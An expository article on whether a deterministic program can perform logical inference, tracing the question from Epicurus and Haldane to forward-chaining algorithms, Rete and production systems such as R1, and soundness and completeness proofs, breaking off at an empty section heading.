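# Whether a deterministic program can perform logical inference

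## Can a belief be both caused and reasoned?

Logical inference is drawing a conclusion from premises that guarantee it. A computer program is deterministic if each of its states determines the next. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program can infer anything, or whether it only prints what someone who had made the inference would write. This disagreement comes from an older one about whether a person can hold a belief for reasons if earlier causes produced it.

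The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) argued that someone who says all things happen by necessity cannot criticise someone who denies it, since he has to admit that the denial also happened by necessity. EpicureanFriends' *There is no necessity to live under the control of necessity* quotes the passage in Cyril Bailey's translation.

The remark can be read in two ways. Criticism may mean blame, and blaming a person for an opinion seems pointless if that person could not have thought otherwise. This reading fits the letter to Menoeceus, preserved in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, in which Epicurus wrote that some things happen of necessity, others by chance and others through our own agency, and that necessity destroys responsibility. But criticism may also mean giving reasons, and this is the reading that bears on inference. The philosopher Karl Popper read the remark this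 way in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* (1977). He argued that an opinion which results from anything other than weighing the pros and cons does not deserve to be taken seriously, and that the believer in necessity has put his own opinion in that class. On Popper's account, the believer may be right, but he cannot present his view as the outcome of an argument.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane revived the difficulty in the twentieth century. In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927), he considered whether any part of him would survive his death. He thought it improbable, because blows on the head, fever, anaesthetics and lack of oxygen had each made him unconscious, so his mind plainly depended on the state of his brain. Still, he denied that the mind was a mere by-product of matter. If the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental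 processes, he argued, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. They might be "sound chemically" without being sound logically. He compared accepting this view to sawing away the branch he was sitting on, because he would lose his grounds for believing that his brain consisted of atoms, and so for accepting the view itself.

Even if every step of the argument holds, atoms might still determine thoughts. At most, it follows that nobody could have a good reason to think so. Haldane went further and concluded that matter does not wholly condition mind.

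Five years later, Haldane (1932) sharpened the point in *Inequality of Man*. If his opinions resulted from chemical processes in his brain, "they are determined by the laws of chemistry, not those of logic." His example was transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. Between about 1400 and 1550, people whose brains lacked the chemical processes that go with believing the doctrine risked being burned as heretics. During the next century, disbelief had a similar survival value. Yet if the doctrine was true before the Reformation, Luther and Calvin did not make it false. Belief changed with the danger, and the doctrine's truth or falsehood played no part in explaining who held it.

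Smilde (2011), in *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, Miracles*, records that when a 1934 volume reprinted the essay, Haldane added a footnote saying he no longer found the argument so convincing. By 1940 he had become a materialist. Haldane (1940), in *Why I am a Materialist*, recalled that he had long treated himself as a chemical system in the laboratory. For instance, he had predicted from the way dogs excrete acid that eating ammonium chloride would make his own body more acid, and it did. Outside the laboratory he had remained "a rather vague sort of idealist", someone who puts mind before matter, partly because he could not see what guaranteed that thoughts would be logical if they depended on brain chemistry. He credited the writings of Engels and Lenin, and recent science, with solving his difficulties. But most of his explanation concerned perception and truth, and he hardly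 returned to the question about logic. Reppert (2023), in *Haldane vs. Haldane*, likewise finds no rebuttal of the earlier argument in the 1940 essay.

Haldane withdrew his argument in a 1954 article, "I Repent an Error". By then C. S. Lewis had quoted the 1927 passage in *Miracles* (1947), and the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had publicly debated Lewis's own version of the argument with him. Philosophers now call this family of arguments the argument from reason. Its defenders hold that rational inference could not exist if all thoughts had only non-rational physical causes. Computing machines changed Haldane's mind. According to a summary by Benjamin Fain, which Reppert passes on, computers act in accordance with the laws of physics yet also in full accordance with the laws of logic, and the brain may be the same sort of thing. According to *From Mechanism to Mind* (1953), symbolic logic,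 which the mathematician George Boole had helped to develop, had made it possible for calculating machines to carry out trains of logical reasoning.

In 1932 Haldane wrote that the laws of chemistry, *not* those of logic, determined his opinions, as though a process could conform to only one set of laws at a time. A machine that runs on physics and gives exactly the results that logic requires conforms to both. Popper agreed that this defeats the claim as Haldane worded it, but thought that a repaired version would stand. Giving the results that logic requires may not be enough for inference, since a printed multiplication table gives correct products without multiplying.

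### Arguments and inferences

In logic, an argument consists of some statements, called premises, and a further statement, called the conclusion, that someone might base on them. For example, from the premises that the bakery never opens on Mondays and that today is Monday, someone might conclude that the bakery will not open today.

The bakery argument is valid, which means that its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are all true. The two premises therefore entail the conclusion. Popper gave this definition as a test, in which an argument is valid if and only if no argument of the same logical form has true premises and a false conclusion. Such an argument would be a counterexample. A similar argument about the bakery fails this test. If someone reasons that the bakery never opens on Mondays and will not open today, so today is Monday, the same argument made on a Thursday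 when the baker has flu is a counterexample, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false.

If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true. A valid argument can still have false premises, so the original argument would remain valid even if the bakery had changed its hours last week. But if the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. If the shop is selling bread at noon, then either it opens on some Mondays or today is not Monday.

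Premises can entail a conclusion even if nobody ever thinks of the argument, whereas an inference is a process in which a particular reasoner moves from premises to a conclusion at a particular time. Suppose Anna remembers at breakfast that the bakery is closed on Mondays, sees on the calendar that it is Monday, and infers that she will have to do without fresh bread. Her neighbour Ben also knows the rule and what day it is, but he never puts the two together, and he walks to the bakery. When he sees its dark window, he comes to believe what Anna believes. The premises entail the conclusion regardless of who considers them, but only Anna inferred it from them. Ben believes it because he saw the window.

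Many writers use "inference" for both an argument and the event of drawing its conclusion. Popper, for example, describes his definition of validity as a definition of valid inference. This causes trouble here because Haldane's worry, like Epicurus's on the reading about reasons, concerns only the event. A cause in someone's brain cannot make a valid argument invalid, but it might replace the reasoning, so that the person ends up believing the conclusion without having reasoned to it.

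### Determinism and materialism

Determinism is the thesis that each state of a system fixes the next. In his review of *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books (1983), the biologist John Maynard Smith traced the strongest version of determinism to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it to the whole universe. Laplace held that an intelligence that knew all the laws of physics, and the position and velocity of everything at one moment, could work out the entire future. Calling a program deterministic is a much more modest claim about one system.

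Materialism is the thesis that everything is physical, including minds. People often hold it together with determinism, and arguments against one are easily mistaken for arguments against the other, but each can be true without the other. Haldane's 1932 essay gives the example of salt thrown on a fire, whose sodium atoms take up extra energy and then give it off as yellow light. Physicists can say how long half of the atoms will take to do this, but for any single atom they can give only a probability. A world made entirely of such atoms would be physical but not deterministic. Conversely, the German philosopher Leibniz held that souls are immaterial but that each state of a soul follows from the state before.

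Epicurus was a materialist who held that the soul itself consists of atoms. To make room for human agency, he supposed that atoms sometimes swerve slightly from their paths, and Popper suggested that the remark about necessity may have been Epicurus's central argument for the swerve. When Haldane rejected materialism, by contrast, he was not much troubled by determinism. He remarked in the same essay that the scientific study of behaviour shows most of our actions, and most of our moral choices in particular, to be "rigidly determined".

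Haldane's 1927 sentence supposes that the motions of atoms *wholly determine* his thinking, which combines the idea that thinking is physical with the idea that it is determined. The two can be considered separately. If the atoms moved partly at random, his beliefs would result from chemistry and luck, which is no more logical than chemistry alone, so his worry doesn't depend on determinism. If a law-governed immaterial soul replaced the brain, the objection about chemistry would no longer apply, but the objection about necessity would remain.

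Both objections apply to a program running on a computer, because the program is deterministic and the computer is a physical object. If such a program can infer, then neither determinism nor being physical rules out inference. If it cannot, that alone does not show whether the reason is determinism, being physical, or the lack of something else that people have.

A machine can be deterministic for all practical purposes even though its atoms are not, because uncertainty about single atoms can become negligible in anything large enough to handle. Haldane worked out the odds for a pin's head, which contains about 10¹⁹ atoms. If physicists predict that half of them will undergo some process, the chance that the prediction is off by even one atom in a million is smaller than the chance of a hundred thousand bridge deals in a row giving every player a complete suit.

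### Three requirements for inference

Anna at breakfast did several things at once, and a reasoner might manage some of them without the others. Three requirements keep them apart.

The validity requirement is that the conclusion follows from the premises. Someone who concludes that it must be Monday because the bakery is shut has "inferred" the day in the ordinary sense, but not in the strict logical sense. Ben's step from the dark window to the closed shop is sensible, but it is not a strict logical inference either, because a dark window only makes it likely that the shop is closed.

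The dependence requirement is that the reasoner reaches the conclusion because of the premises and would not have reached it in that way without them. A pessimist who expects to find the bakery shut every day will be right on Monday. He may even know the rule and the date, but his belief does not depend on either, so he fails the requirement even though the argument available to him is valid. The words "in that way" are needed because Anna, had she forgotten the rule, might still have learned the truth by walking to the shop, though she could not have inferred it from the rule and the calendar. Haldane's believers in transubstantiation also fail the requirement. As he described them, their opinion would have come and gone with the threat of burning, whatever the arguments for it were.

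The understanding requirement is that the premises mean something to the reasoner and that the reasoner takes them to support the conclusion. Suppose a copyist has the bakery argument in a language he cannot read, with instructions to write out the third sentence whenever the first two appear on his desk. What he writes follows from the first two sentences and depends on them, since he writes nothing if either is missing. Many people would still deny that he had concluded anything about a bakery.

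Haldane did not separate these requirements. When he wrote that he had no reason to suppose his beliefs true, he may have meant that nothing made his conclusions follow from his premises, that his premises did not help produce his conclusions, or that atoms cannot grasp a reason. A reply that answers one of these worries may not answer the others.

A forward-chaining program is a convenient test case for the requirements of validity, dependence and understanding. It starts from known facts, applies if-then rules to them and adds each new conclusion to the facts, until nothing new appears or it has answered the question. A person can follow every step of a program with four rules and four facts about the wiring of a house, so it has no hidden steps where some unexplained freedom could affect the result. The program must meet each requirement separately, since meeting one does not guarantee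 meeting the next. A proof can establish whether its conclusions follow from the premises. One can begin to check whether they depend on the premises by deleting a fact and running the program again. Philosophers have not agreed on what would count as a check for understanding.

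## How a forward-chaining program derives a conclusion

The program's four facts and four rules concern a single light. Power from the street feeds a wire, w5. A circuit breaker, cb1, joins w5 to another wire, w3. A switch, s3, joins w3 to w4, and w4 runs to the light, l2. Anyone who knows that the street has power, the breaker works, the switch is up and the bulb is good can work out that the light is lit. The program starts from eight lines:

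```
live_outside
ok_cb1
up_s3
ok_l2
live_w5 if live_outside
live_w3 if live_w5 and ok_cb1
live_w4 if live_w3 and up_s3
lit_l2  if live_w4 and ok_l2
```

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 5.2*, use ten facts and twelve rules to describe a larger house with two lights, three switches, two breakers and two power outlets. The eight lines above are the part of that description that determines whether l2 is lit.

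### Definite clauses

Each line is a definite clause, which is either a fact or a rule of the form "if A and B and so on, then C". A rule has exactly one conclusion and any number of conditions, and a fact counts as a rule with no conditions.

Many ordinary statements do not fit this form, such as "Either the breaker has tripped or the bulb has failed" and "The light is not lit". A rule in this form is equivalent to a list of alternatives. The last rule, for example, is false only if live_w4 and ok_l2 are true and lit_l2 is false, so it means "live_w4 is false, or ok_l2 is false, or lit_l2 is true". Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Reasoning with Horn Clauses*, define a definite clause as such a list with exactly one positive alternative. If a clause had two positive alternatives, a program might have to assume each in turn and see what followed. With only one, it can add conclusions to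 what it already has.

### The algorithm

The program uses a single rule of logic, a general form of modus ponens, by which "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A". Once the program has derived every condition of a clause, it may derive the clause's conclusion.

A person applying this rule by hand might read down the list until they found a rule whose conditions were all known, write down its conclusion, and start again from the top. To avoid this rereading, the program stores a count of each rule's unmet conditions. It also keeps an agenda, which is a queue of known items it has not yet processed, and a record of the items it has processed, called "inferred" below.

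```
for each rule, set its count to the number of its conditions
set inferred to empty
put the known facts on the agenda, in order

while the agenda is not empty:
    remove the item at the front of the agenda
    if it is the item in question, return yes
    if it is not in inferred:
        add it to inferred
        for each rule that has it as a condition:
            subtract 1 from the rule's count
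            if the count is now 0:
                add the rule's conclusion to the back of the agenda

return no
```

Suppose the question is whether lit_l2 is true. The table lists each item the program removes, followed by the four counts and the agenda after the program processes that item. Each rule appears under the name of its conclusion.

| Step | Item removed | live_w5 | live_w3 | live_w4 | lit_l2 | Agenda afterwards |
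|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | live_outside, ok_cb1, up_s3, ok_l2 |
| 1 | live_outside | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ok_cb1, up_s3, ok_l2, live_w5 |
| 2 | ok_cb1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | up_s3, ok_l2, live_w5 |
| 3 | up_s3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ok_l2, live_w5 |
| 4 | ok_l2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | live_w5 |
| 5 | live_w5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | live_w3 |
| 6 | live_w3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | live_w4 |
| 7 | live_w4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lit_l2 |
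| 8 | lit_l2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | empty |

At step 1 the count for the live_w5 rule falls to zero, so live_w5 joins the queue behind three facts. Steps 2 to 4 process those facts, and each leaves a rule with one condition still unmet. In steps 5 to 7, each item completes a rule, and the conclusions follow the path of the current along the wires to the light. At step 8, after seven subtractions in total, the program removes lit_l2, finds that it matches the query and returns yes.

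The record matters only when an item reaches the agenda more than once, which does not happen in this run. If a second breaker, cb2, also joined w5 to w3 and both breakers worked, two rules would each put live_w3 on the agenda. Without the record, the program would process live_w3 twice and subtract 2 from the count of the live_w4 rule. The count would reach zero even with the switch down, and the program would wrongly derive that w4 was live.

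A "no" from the program means only that it cannot derive the item from the clauses it has. If the question is whether wire w6 is live, the eight-line program works through all eight items, empties its agenda and returns "no", because none of its rules mentions w6. In Poole and Mackworth's full house example, w6 is live. Proof is needed both that the program is sound, meaning every "yes" is correct given the clauses, and that it is complete, meaning it never returns "no" for something the clauses entail.

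### Why the program is fast

The counts keep the running time proportional to the size of the rules. Because of the record, the program processes each item only once, so each condition of each rule causes at most one subtraction. The four rules have seven conditions in total, so there are at most seven subtractions. Each count reaches zero at most once, so the four rules add at most four items to the four facts, and the program removes at most eight items. The run in the table reaches both limits.

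The program must also find the rules that have a given condition without searching the whole list, so it builds an index of them before it starts. With this index, a set of rules twice as long takes at most about twice as long to run. The section *Propositional Definite Clauses* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the same result. In a chain of a thousand one-condition rules, written with the last link first, the person who rereads the list would read about half a million rules, while the program would make a thousand subtractions.

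### Where determinism enters

Poole and Mackworth describe the procedure more loosely. At each step, it selects any clause whose conditions it has already derived and whose conclusion it has not, so many different runs are possible. The queue removes most of this freedom because the program always takes the item at the front. The programmer still has to fix the order in which the program goes through rules that share a condition, and the order in which they are written is enough. The program is then deterministic, because the agenda, counts and record at each step determine what they will be at the next.

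Logic therefore determines which conclusions the program may add, and the queue determines the order in which it adds them. The order does not affect what the program can eventually derive. Processing an item never raises a count, so a rule that is ready to fire stays ready, and if the program runs until its agenda is empty, the same rules fire whatever the order. In the wiring example, the number of steps also stays the same, because lit_l2 depends on all seven other items and must come last. A version that drew items from the agenda at random would not be deterministic, but it would still return yes at the eighth item.

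### Backward chaining

A program can also start from the question, a method called backward chaining. To find out whether lit_l2 is true, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and replaces the question with the rule's conditions, live_w4 and ok_l2. It then replaces live_w4 with live_w3 and up_s3, and continues until only known facts remain. Prolog, a programming language based on definite clauses, works this way. Backward chaining ignores clauses irrelevant to the question, whereas a forward-chaining program given Poole and Mackworth's full house may also derive that both power outlets are live. But if the list has a rule that w4 is live if w3 is, followed by a rule that w3 is live if w4 is, a simple backward-chaining program that tries rules in order will alternate between the two questions forever. Backward chaining can also repeat the same work many times. In a set of rules given by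 Brachman and Levesque, each item can be derived from either of two items on the level below. With no facts to end the search, backward chaining fails only after about 2ᵏ steps for an item k levels up, which is over a billion steps at thirty levels. A forward-chaining program given the same rules starts with an empty agenda and returns no at once.

### Rules with variables

To the program, live_w5 is a single symbol with no parts. Nothing connects it to live_w3 except the rule that mentions both, and an electrician who wanted to describe the house next door would have to write every rule again. Poole and Mackworth's *Relational representation of the electrical example* (2023) replaces the rules about particular wires with a general one:

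```
live(W) if connected_to(W, W1) and live(W1)
```

The variables W and W1 can stand for any wire or for the outside supply. Clauses such as "connected_to(w4, w3) if up(s3)" describe the particular house. According to the textbook's section on *Datalog*, a language for rules of this kind, this separates general knowledge about how switches work from knowledge about one building.

To use the general rule, a program has to find values for the variables that turn both conditions into known facts. Given live(outside) and connected_to(w5, outside), it can set W to w5 and W1 to outside, and derive live(w5). It later derives live(w3) and live(w4) from the same rule, so a rule can now fire many times. Counting unmet conditions is no longer enough, because the program must also check that the live wire is the one at the other end of the connection.

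Searching for values that agree across a rule's conditions can be slow. If a rule has three conditions and 300 facts might match each one, there are 27 million combinations to consider. Some rules also never stop producing conclusions. If a rule can build new names from old ones, as "the successor of x" does for numbers, there may be infinitely many facts to derive. Brachman and Levesque note that no procedure can settle every question for rules of this kind. A Datalog program cannot build new names, so it can derive only finitely many facts and always stops.

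### The Rete algorithm

Forgy (1982) reports in *Rete* that some rule-based programs spent more than nine-tenths of their running time on matching, which means checking which rules applied. Most of this work was repeated because the facts hardly changed from one step to the next and many rules shared conditions.

The Rete algorithm (*rete* is Latin for "net") combines the conditions of all the rules into one network of small tests. When a fact changes, the program sends only a description of that change through the network. Some points in the network test a single feature of a fact, such as whether it describes a goal or whether its operator is a multiplication sign. Others join two facts that have the same value for a shared variable. Each joining point stores the facts that have reached it from either side, so it can match them with facts that arrive later. If two rules share a test, the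 network contains it only once.

Forgy's example has two rules for simplifying algebra, one for 0 + x and one for 0 × x. Both require a goal of simplifying some expression, and an expression with that name whose first term is 0. The rules share these tests and differ only in whether the operator must be a plus sign or a multiplication sign. Suppose the program first adds a goal to simplify expression 17. The goal passes its tests, and the joining points for both rules store it. The program then adds the fact that expression 17 is 0 × X. This fact passes the multiplication test but fails the addition test, so it reaches only the multiplication rule's joining point. There the program finds that the names in the goal and the expression match, and it reports that the multiplication rule applies. If the program later deletes the expression, a message marked with a minus sign follows the same path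 and removes the stored copy.

These stored facts serve the same purpose as the counts in the wiring program. Forgy mentions earlier programs that stored a count with each condition, but they still had to check each promising rule afterwards. A Rete network finds the matching combinations directly. The gain depends on the rules. In the best case, the time for each firing does not depend on the number of facts and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. In the worst case, a rule with C conditions can produce a number of partial matches proportional to W to the power C, where W is the number of facts. Forgy advises against the method where most of the data changes at every step, since the stored matches would go out of date almost as soon as the program made them.

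### Rules that act

Forgy developed the algorithm for production systems, programs made of if-then rules called productions. The "then" part of a production is a list of actions. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981) describes OPS5, a language in which these actions can add, change or delete items in the program's working memory. The interpreter, the program that runs the productions, repeatedly finds every production whose conditions the working memory satisfies, chooses one and carries out its actions.

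Some productions are definite clauses in another notation, such as "If w3 is live and s3 is up, add that w4 is live." Others change the situation instead of describing it, so they are neither true nor false. For example, a program that manages a house might have a production that, whenever someone wants to save power and s3 is up, deletes the fact that s3 is up and adds that it is down. Kowalski (2010), in *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, divides productions into reactive rules (which resemble instinctive responses to a stimulus), rules that break a goal into smaller goals, and rules that draw conclusions from the facts the program already has. In his view, only the last kind performs genuine logical forward reasoning.

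When productions can delete facts, the order in which they fire can change the outcome. Suppose that s3 is up, w3 is live and someone wants to save power. If the power-saving production fires first, the switch goes down and the program never derives that w4 is live. If the other production fires first, the program derives that w4 is live and then turns the switch off. The conclusion is no longer true, but the program keeps it unless it can withdraw conclusions.

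A production system needs a policy for choosing among the productions that could fire, which Forgy calls conflict resolution. LEX, one of the two policies in OPS5, first discards any match that has already fired, because early production systems could get stuck firing one production on the same data indefinitely. It then prefers matches that use the most recent items in working memory, which helps a program finish a task it has begun. If matches are tied, it prefers the production with the most tests in its conditions, on the grounds that a more specific production is more likely to suit the case. If a tie remains, the interpreter is to "make an arbitrary selection".

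"Arbitrary" means that a programmer should not rely on any particular choice, but the choice need not be random. An interpreter that always took the first match on its internal list would comply with the manual and be deterministic. Two such interpreters could still give different results from the same productions if their lists were in different orders, which cannot happen with definite clauses.

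The best-known production system of the period was R1, which John McDermott wrote in OPS4, the predecessor of OPS5, for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX-11/780 computer as a collection of parts, about 90 in a typical order, and someone had to check that none were missing and decide how they fitted together. McDermott (1980) explains in *R1* that the program took in a customer's order, added any missing parts and produced diagrams for the technician who assembled the machine. When the program was assigning devices and had found two unused controllers of the right type and a disk drive with two ports, one of its 772 rules assigned the drive to both controllers.

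On average, each rule could be followed by any of three others, so the number of possible sequences was enormous. But R1 found an acceptable arrangement with very little trial and error, because the conditions of its rules were almost always enough to tell a good next step from a bad one. It sometimes had to try several sequences only when ordering the modules along one of the computer's data channels. In a longer report from the same year, also titled *R1* (1980), McDermott wrote that several rules could fire on almost every cycle, and that it often made no difference which did. When it did matter, he relied on the interpreter's built-in preference for special cases. If one match used all the data that another used and more, the interpreter fired the one that used more.

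Digital tested R1 on 50 orders in October and November 1979. R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order, in about two and a half minutes of computing time, and six experts spent between one and two hours checking each result. The experts found twelve pieces of faulty knowledge. R1 had applied the faulty rules as reliably as the good ones. After McDermott's team corrected the errors, it configured all of the orders correctly.

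In 1980 McDermott thought that refining and extending the knowledge in such a program was "quite easy", since each rule was more or less separate. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program, by then called XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so difficult to change that Digital had designed a new rule language and was writing a successor in it.

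## Why the program's conclusions follow from its premises

The wiring program answered yes when asked whether the light l2 is lit. That answer is valid if lit_l2 is true in every case where all eight clauses are true. Here a case is an assignment of true or false to each of the eight symbols, so there are 2⁸ = 256 cases. Logicians call a case where every clause is true a model of the clauses.

There are only eight symbols, so a person can check the answer by hand. The four facts must be true, which leaves 16 possible assignments of true and false to the other four symbols. Since live_outside is true, the first rule is true only if live_w5 is true, which leaves eight. In the same way, the other three rules require live_w3, live_w4 and lit_l2 to be true, each halving the number of assignments. This leaves one assignment, in which all eight symbols are true. It is the only model of the clauses,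 and lit_l2 is true in it, so the clauses entail lit_l2.

If someone deletes the fact up_s3, the clauses have four models. The other three facts, live_w5 and live_w3 are true in all four, and the remaining symbols vary:

| up_s3 | live_w4 | lit_l2 | A situation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | The switch is up and the light is on |
| false | true | true | The switch is down, but another supply feeds w4 |
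| false | false | true | The switch is down, but the lamp has its own battery |
| false | false | false | The switch is down and the light is off |

lit_l2 is false in the last model, so it no longer follows. The second and third models are possible because the rules give one way for w4 to be live and one way for the light to be lit, without excluding others.

Each new symbol doubles the number of cases, so a house described with 60 symbols has more than a billion billion cases to check. Checking them all would still not show that the program's conclusions follow from its premises for another house. A proof about the program covers every set of definite clauses.

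### Soundness

Suppose all the clauses, both facts and rules, are true. A rule is false only if its conditions are true and its conclusion is false, so a true rule with true conditions must have a true conclusion. The first conclusion the program adds comes from a rule whose conditions are all facts, so it is true. Each later conclusion comes from a rule whose conditions are facts or earlier conclusions, so by induction every conclusion is true.

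Let P be the set of clauses and v any model of P. Let c₁, c₂, … be the symbols in the order they join the agenda.

```
To prove:  v(cₖ) = true, for every k.
Assume:    v(cᵢ) = true, for every i < k.
Step 1:    cₖ joined the agenda, so P contains a clause
             "cₖ if b₁ and … and bₘ"
           with every bⱼ among c₁, …, cₖ₋₁  (m = 0 if cₖ is a fact).
Step 2:    By the assumption, v(b₁) = … = v(bₘ) = true.
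Step 3:    v makes the clause true, so v(cₖ) = true.
```

Since v could be any model, every symbol the program derives is true in every model, so P entails it. Logicians write P ⊢ g for "the program derives g from P" and P ⊨ g for "P entails g". Soundness means that if P ⊢ g, then P ⊨ g.

In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth give the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If the program ever added a symbol that was false in some model, there would be a first such symbol. The conditions of the rule that produced it were established earlier, so they would be true in that model. The rule would then have true conditions and a false conclusion, which is impossible because every rule is true in a model.

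The program adds a rule's conclusion when the rule's count reaches zero, so step 1 holds only if the program has derived all the rule's conditions by then. It has, because it subtracts 1 for each condition only once, when that condition enters the record. Without the record, a count could reach zero too early, as in the house with two breakers.

### Completeness

A program that answered no to every question would be sound, since it would never derive anything. The forward-chaining program is also complete for single symbols, meaning it derives every symbol the clauses entail.

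The program answers no only after its agenda is empty. Let C be the set of everything it has derived by then. Applying the rules again would add nothing to C, so C is a fixed point. Consider the assignment that makes every symbol in C true and every other symbol false. The facts are true because they are all in C. A rule could be false only if all its conditions were in C and its conclusion were not, but then its count would have reached zero and the program would have added the conclusion. Every clause is therefore true, so the assignment is a model. If the clauses entail g, then g is true in every model, including this one. Only symbols in C are true in this model, so g is in C.

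A "no" from the program therefore comes with a counterexample in Popper's sense, a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Without up_s3, the program derives live_outside, ok_cb1, ok_l2, live_w5 and live_w3 and then stops. The last row of the table above is the case in which those five symbols are true and the other three are false.

The proof covers only single symbols. The rule "if s3 is up, l2 is lit" is true in all four models in the table, so the clauses entail it even without the fact up_s3. The program never derives rules, but someone can test this one by adding up_s3 as a temporary fact and checking whether the program derives lit_l2.

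Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, gave both halves of the proof for Datalog, whose rules have variables. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof. They used induction on proof trees. The tree for lit_l2 has lit_l2 at the top, with live_w4 and ok_l2 below it, live_w3 and up_s3 below live_w4, and so on down to the four facts. They showed that the symbols with such trees form a model, and that every other model contains them all.

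### Van Emden and Kowalski's operator

Van Emden and Kowalski (1976), in *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language*, described the fixed point with a single function. It takes any set S of symbols and returns the conclusions of all the clauses whose conditions are in S:

```
T(S) = the set of every h such that P contains
       "h if b₁ and … and bₘ" with b₁, …, bₘ all in S
```

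A fact has no conditions, so T returns all the facts even if S is empty. For the wiring example, applying T to the empty set gives the four facts. Applying T to that result gives the facts and live_w5, and the next three applications add live_w3, live_w4 and lit_l2, one at a time. A sixth application returns the same eight symbols. The program needs eight steps for this because it handles the items in its queue one at a time, whereas T applies every ready clause at once.

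T links derivation to the definition of entailment. A set S describes a model exactly when T(S) contains nothing outside S, since that means no clause has all its conditions in S and its conclusion outside S. Starting from the empty set, the program reaches the smallest model, which contains exactly the symbols that are true in every model.

The starting point matters because T can have more than one fixed point. Suppose the only clauses are "w4 is live if w3 is" and "w3 is live if w4 is". T leaves the empty set unchanged, and also the set with both wires live. The program starts with the empty set, so it ends with it. This is correct, because the clauses are also true in a house with no power.

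### The order of the steps

Soundness and completeness together are a second reason, besides the counts, why the order of the steps does not change what the program derives. Once the agenda is empty, the final set contains every symbol the clauses entail and no others, so it depends only on the clauses.

The result holds well beyond logic programs. T is monotonic, meaning that a larger input set never gives a smaller output set. Apt (2000), in *The Role of Commutativity in Constraint Propagation Algorithms*, proved that if a program keeps applying monotonic functions until none of them changes anything, it reaches the same least fixed point in any order. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, applied the idea to programs that run on many machines, where messages arrive in no fixed order. One of their examples is a deadlock, in which several database transactions each wait for another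 in a circle. Once a machine has seen the whole circle, no later message can undo the finding. A machine that finds no references to a piece of data can't be as sure, because one may still be on its way from another machine. They also describe a theorem, proved by Ameloot and colleagues, that a program can give consistent results without making its machines wait for one another if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, extended the theorem from Datalog to any function whose inputs and outputs have an order.

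The soundness and completeness proofs do not assume that the program is deterministic, so they also cover the version that draws items from the agenda at random.

### A program that runs the rules backwards

A small change to the program produces one that is equally deterministic and reasons badly. It keeps the queue and the record. But when it processes an item, it looks for rules that have the item as their conclusion, and adds their conditions:

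```
while the agenda is not empty:
    remove the item at the front of the agenda
    if it is not in inferred:
        add it to inferred
        for each rule that has it as its conclusion:
            add the rule's conditions to the back of the agenda
```

Suppose a storm has cut the power from the street, and the homeowner has switched off the breaker cb1 and plugged a generator into an outlet on w3. An electrician finds that w3 is live and gives the program the four rules and the single fact live_w3. The program finds the rule "live_w3 if live_w5 and ok_cb1" and adds live_w5 and ok_cb1. From live_w5 it adds live_outside, then stops. Its three conclusions, that the breaker is on, that w5 is live and that the street has power, are all false.

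None of them follows from the premises. The four rules and live_w3 are all true in 60 of the 256 cases, and ok_cb1 is false in half of those. A rule can be true when its reverse is false. *Propositions*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives an example. When AI is fun and a certain person is unhappy, "AI is fun if the person is happy" is true and "the person is happy if AI is fun" is false.

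On an ordinary day, when the street feeds the house, the backward-running program's conclusions about the breaker and the street would be true, so its owner might use it for years without noticing the fault. Running the four rules backwards amounts to forward chaining on reversed rules such as "ok_cb1 if live_w3". If w3 could get power only through the breaker, those reversed rules would be true and the conclusions would follow from them. The program is unsound because it uses the original rules as if they were the reversed ones.

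Backward chaining is sound even though it also moves from conclusions to conditions, because it treats live_w5 and ok_cb1 as goals to prove, not as conclusions. When it returns yes, a program could apply the same rules forwards from the known facts and derive the same answer.

The forward-chaining program and the backward-running one are both deterministic, but only the forward-chaining one is sound. The philosopher James Jordan's complaint that causes give no assurance of truth is therefore correct about determinism by itself. But a deterministic program can give that assurance if its steps preserve truth.

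### False premises and faulty code

Soundness guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. If someone turns s3 off and nobody updates the list of facts, the program will still derive lit_l2, which still follows from its clauses. *Propositions* makes the same point about a designer who enters falsehoods. If the electrician can see that l2 is off, at least one of the eight clauses must be false, but the proof doesn't show which one.

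The proof is also about the algorithm, and a program meant to implement it may contain mistakes. Fast Datalog programs rearrange and combine rules to save time, which can introduce errors. *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (2024) describes a testing tool, Deopt, that found 30 previously unknown bugs in three mature programs. Thirteen were logic bugs, which make a program return wrong results.

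Tantow and colleagues proposed checking the answers instead of the whole program. A fast program outputs a proof tree, and a small separate checker confirms that every item at the bottom of the tree is a known fact and that every other item follows from the items below it by one of the rules. They proved in Lean that the checker accepts a tree exactly when it is valid. For lit_l2, the checker would check eight items. A "no" is also easy to check by hand, by setting everything the program derived to true and everything else to false, then reading through the clauses to see that they are all true.

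### "Or" and "not"

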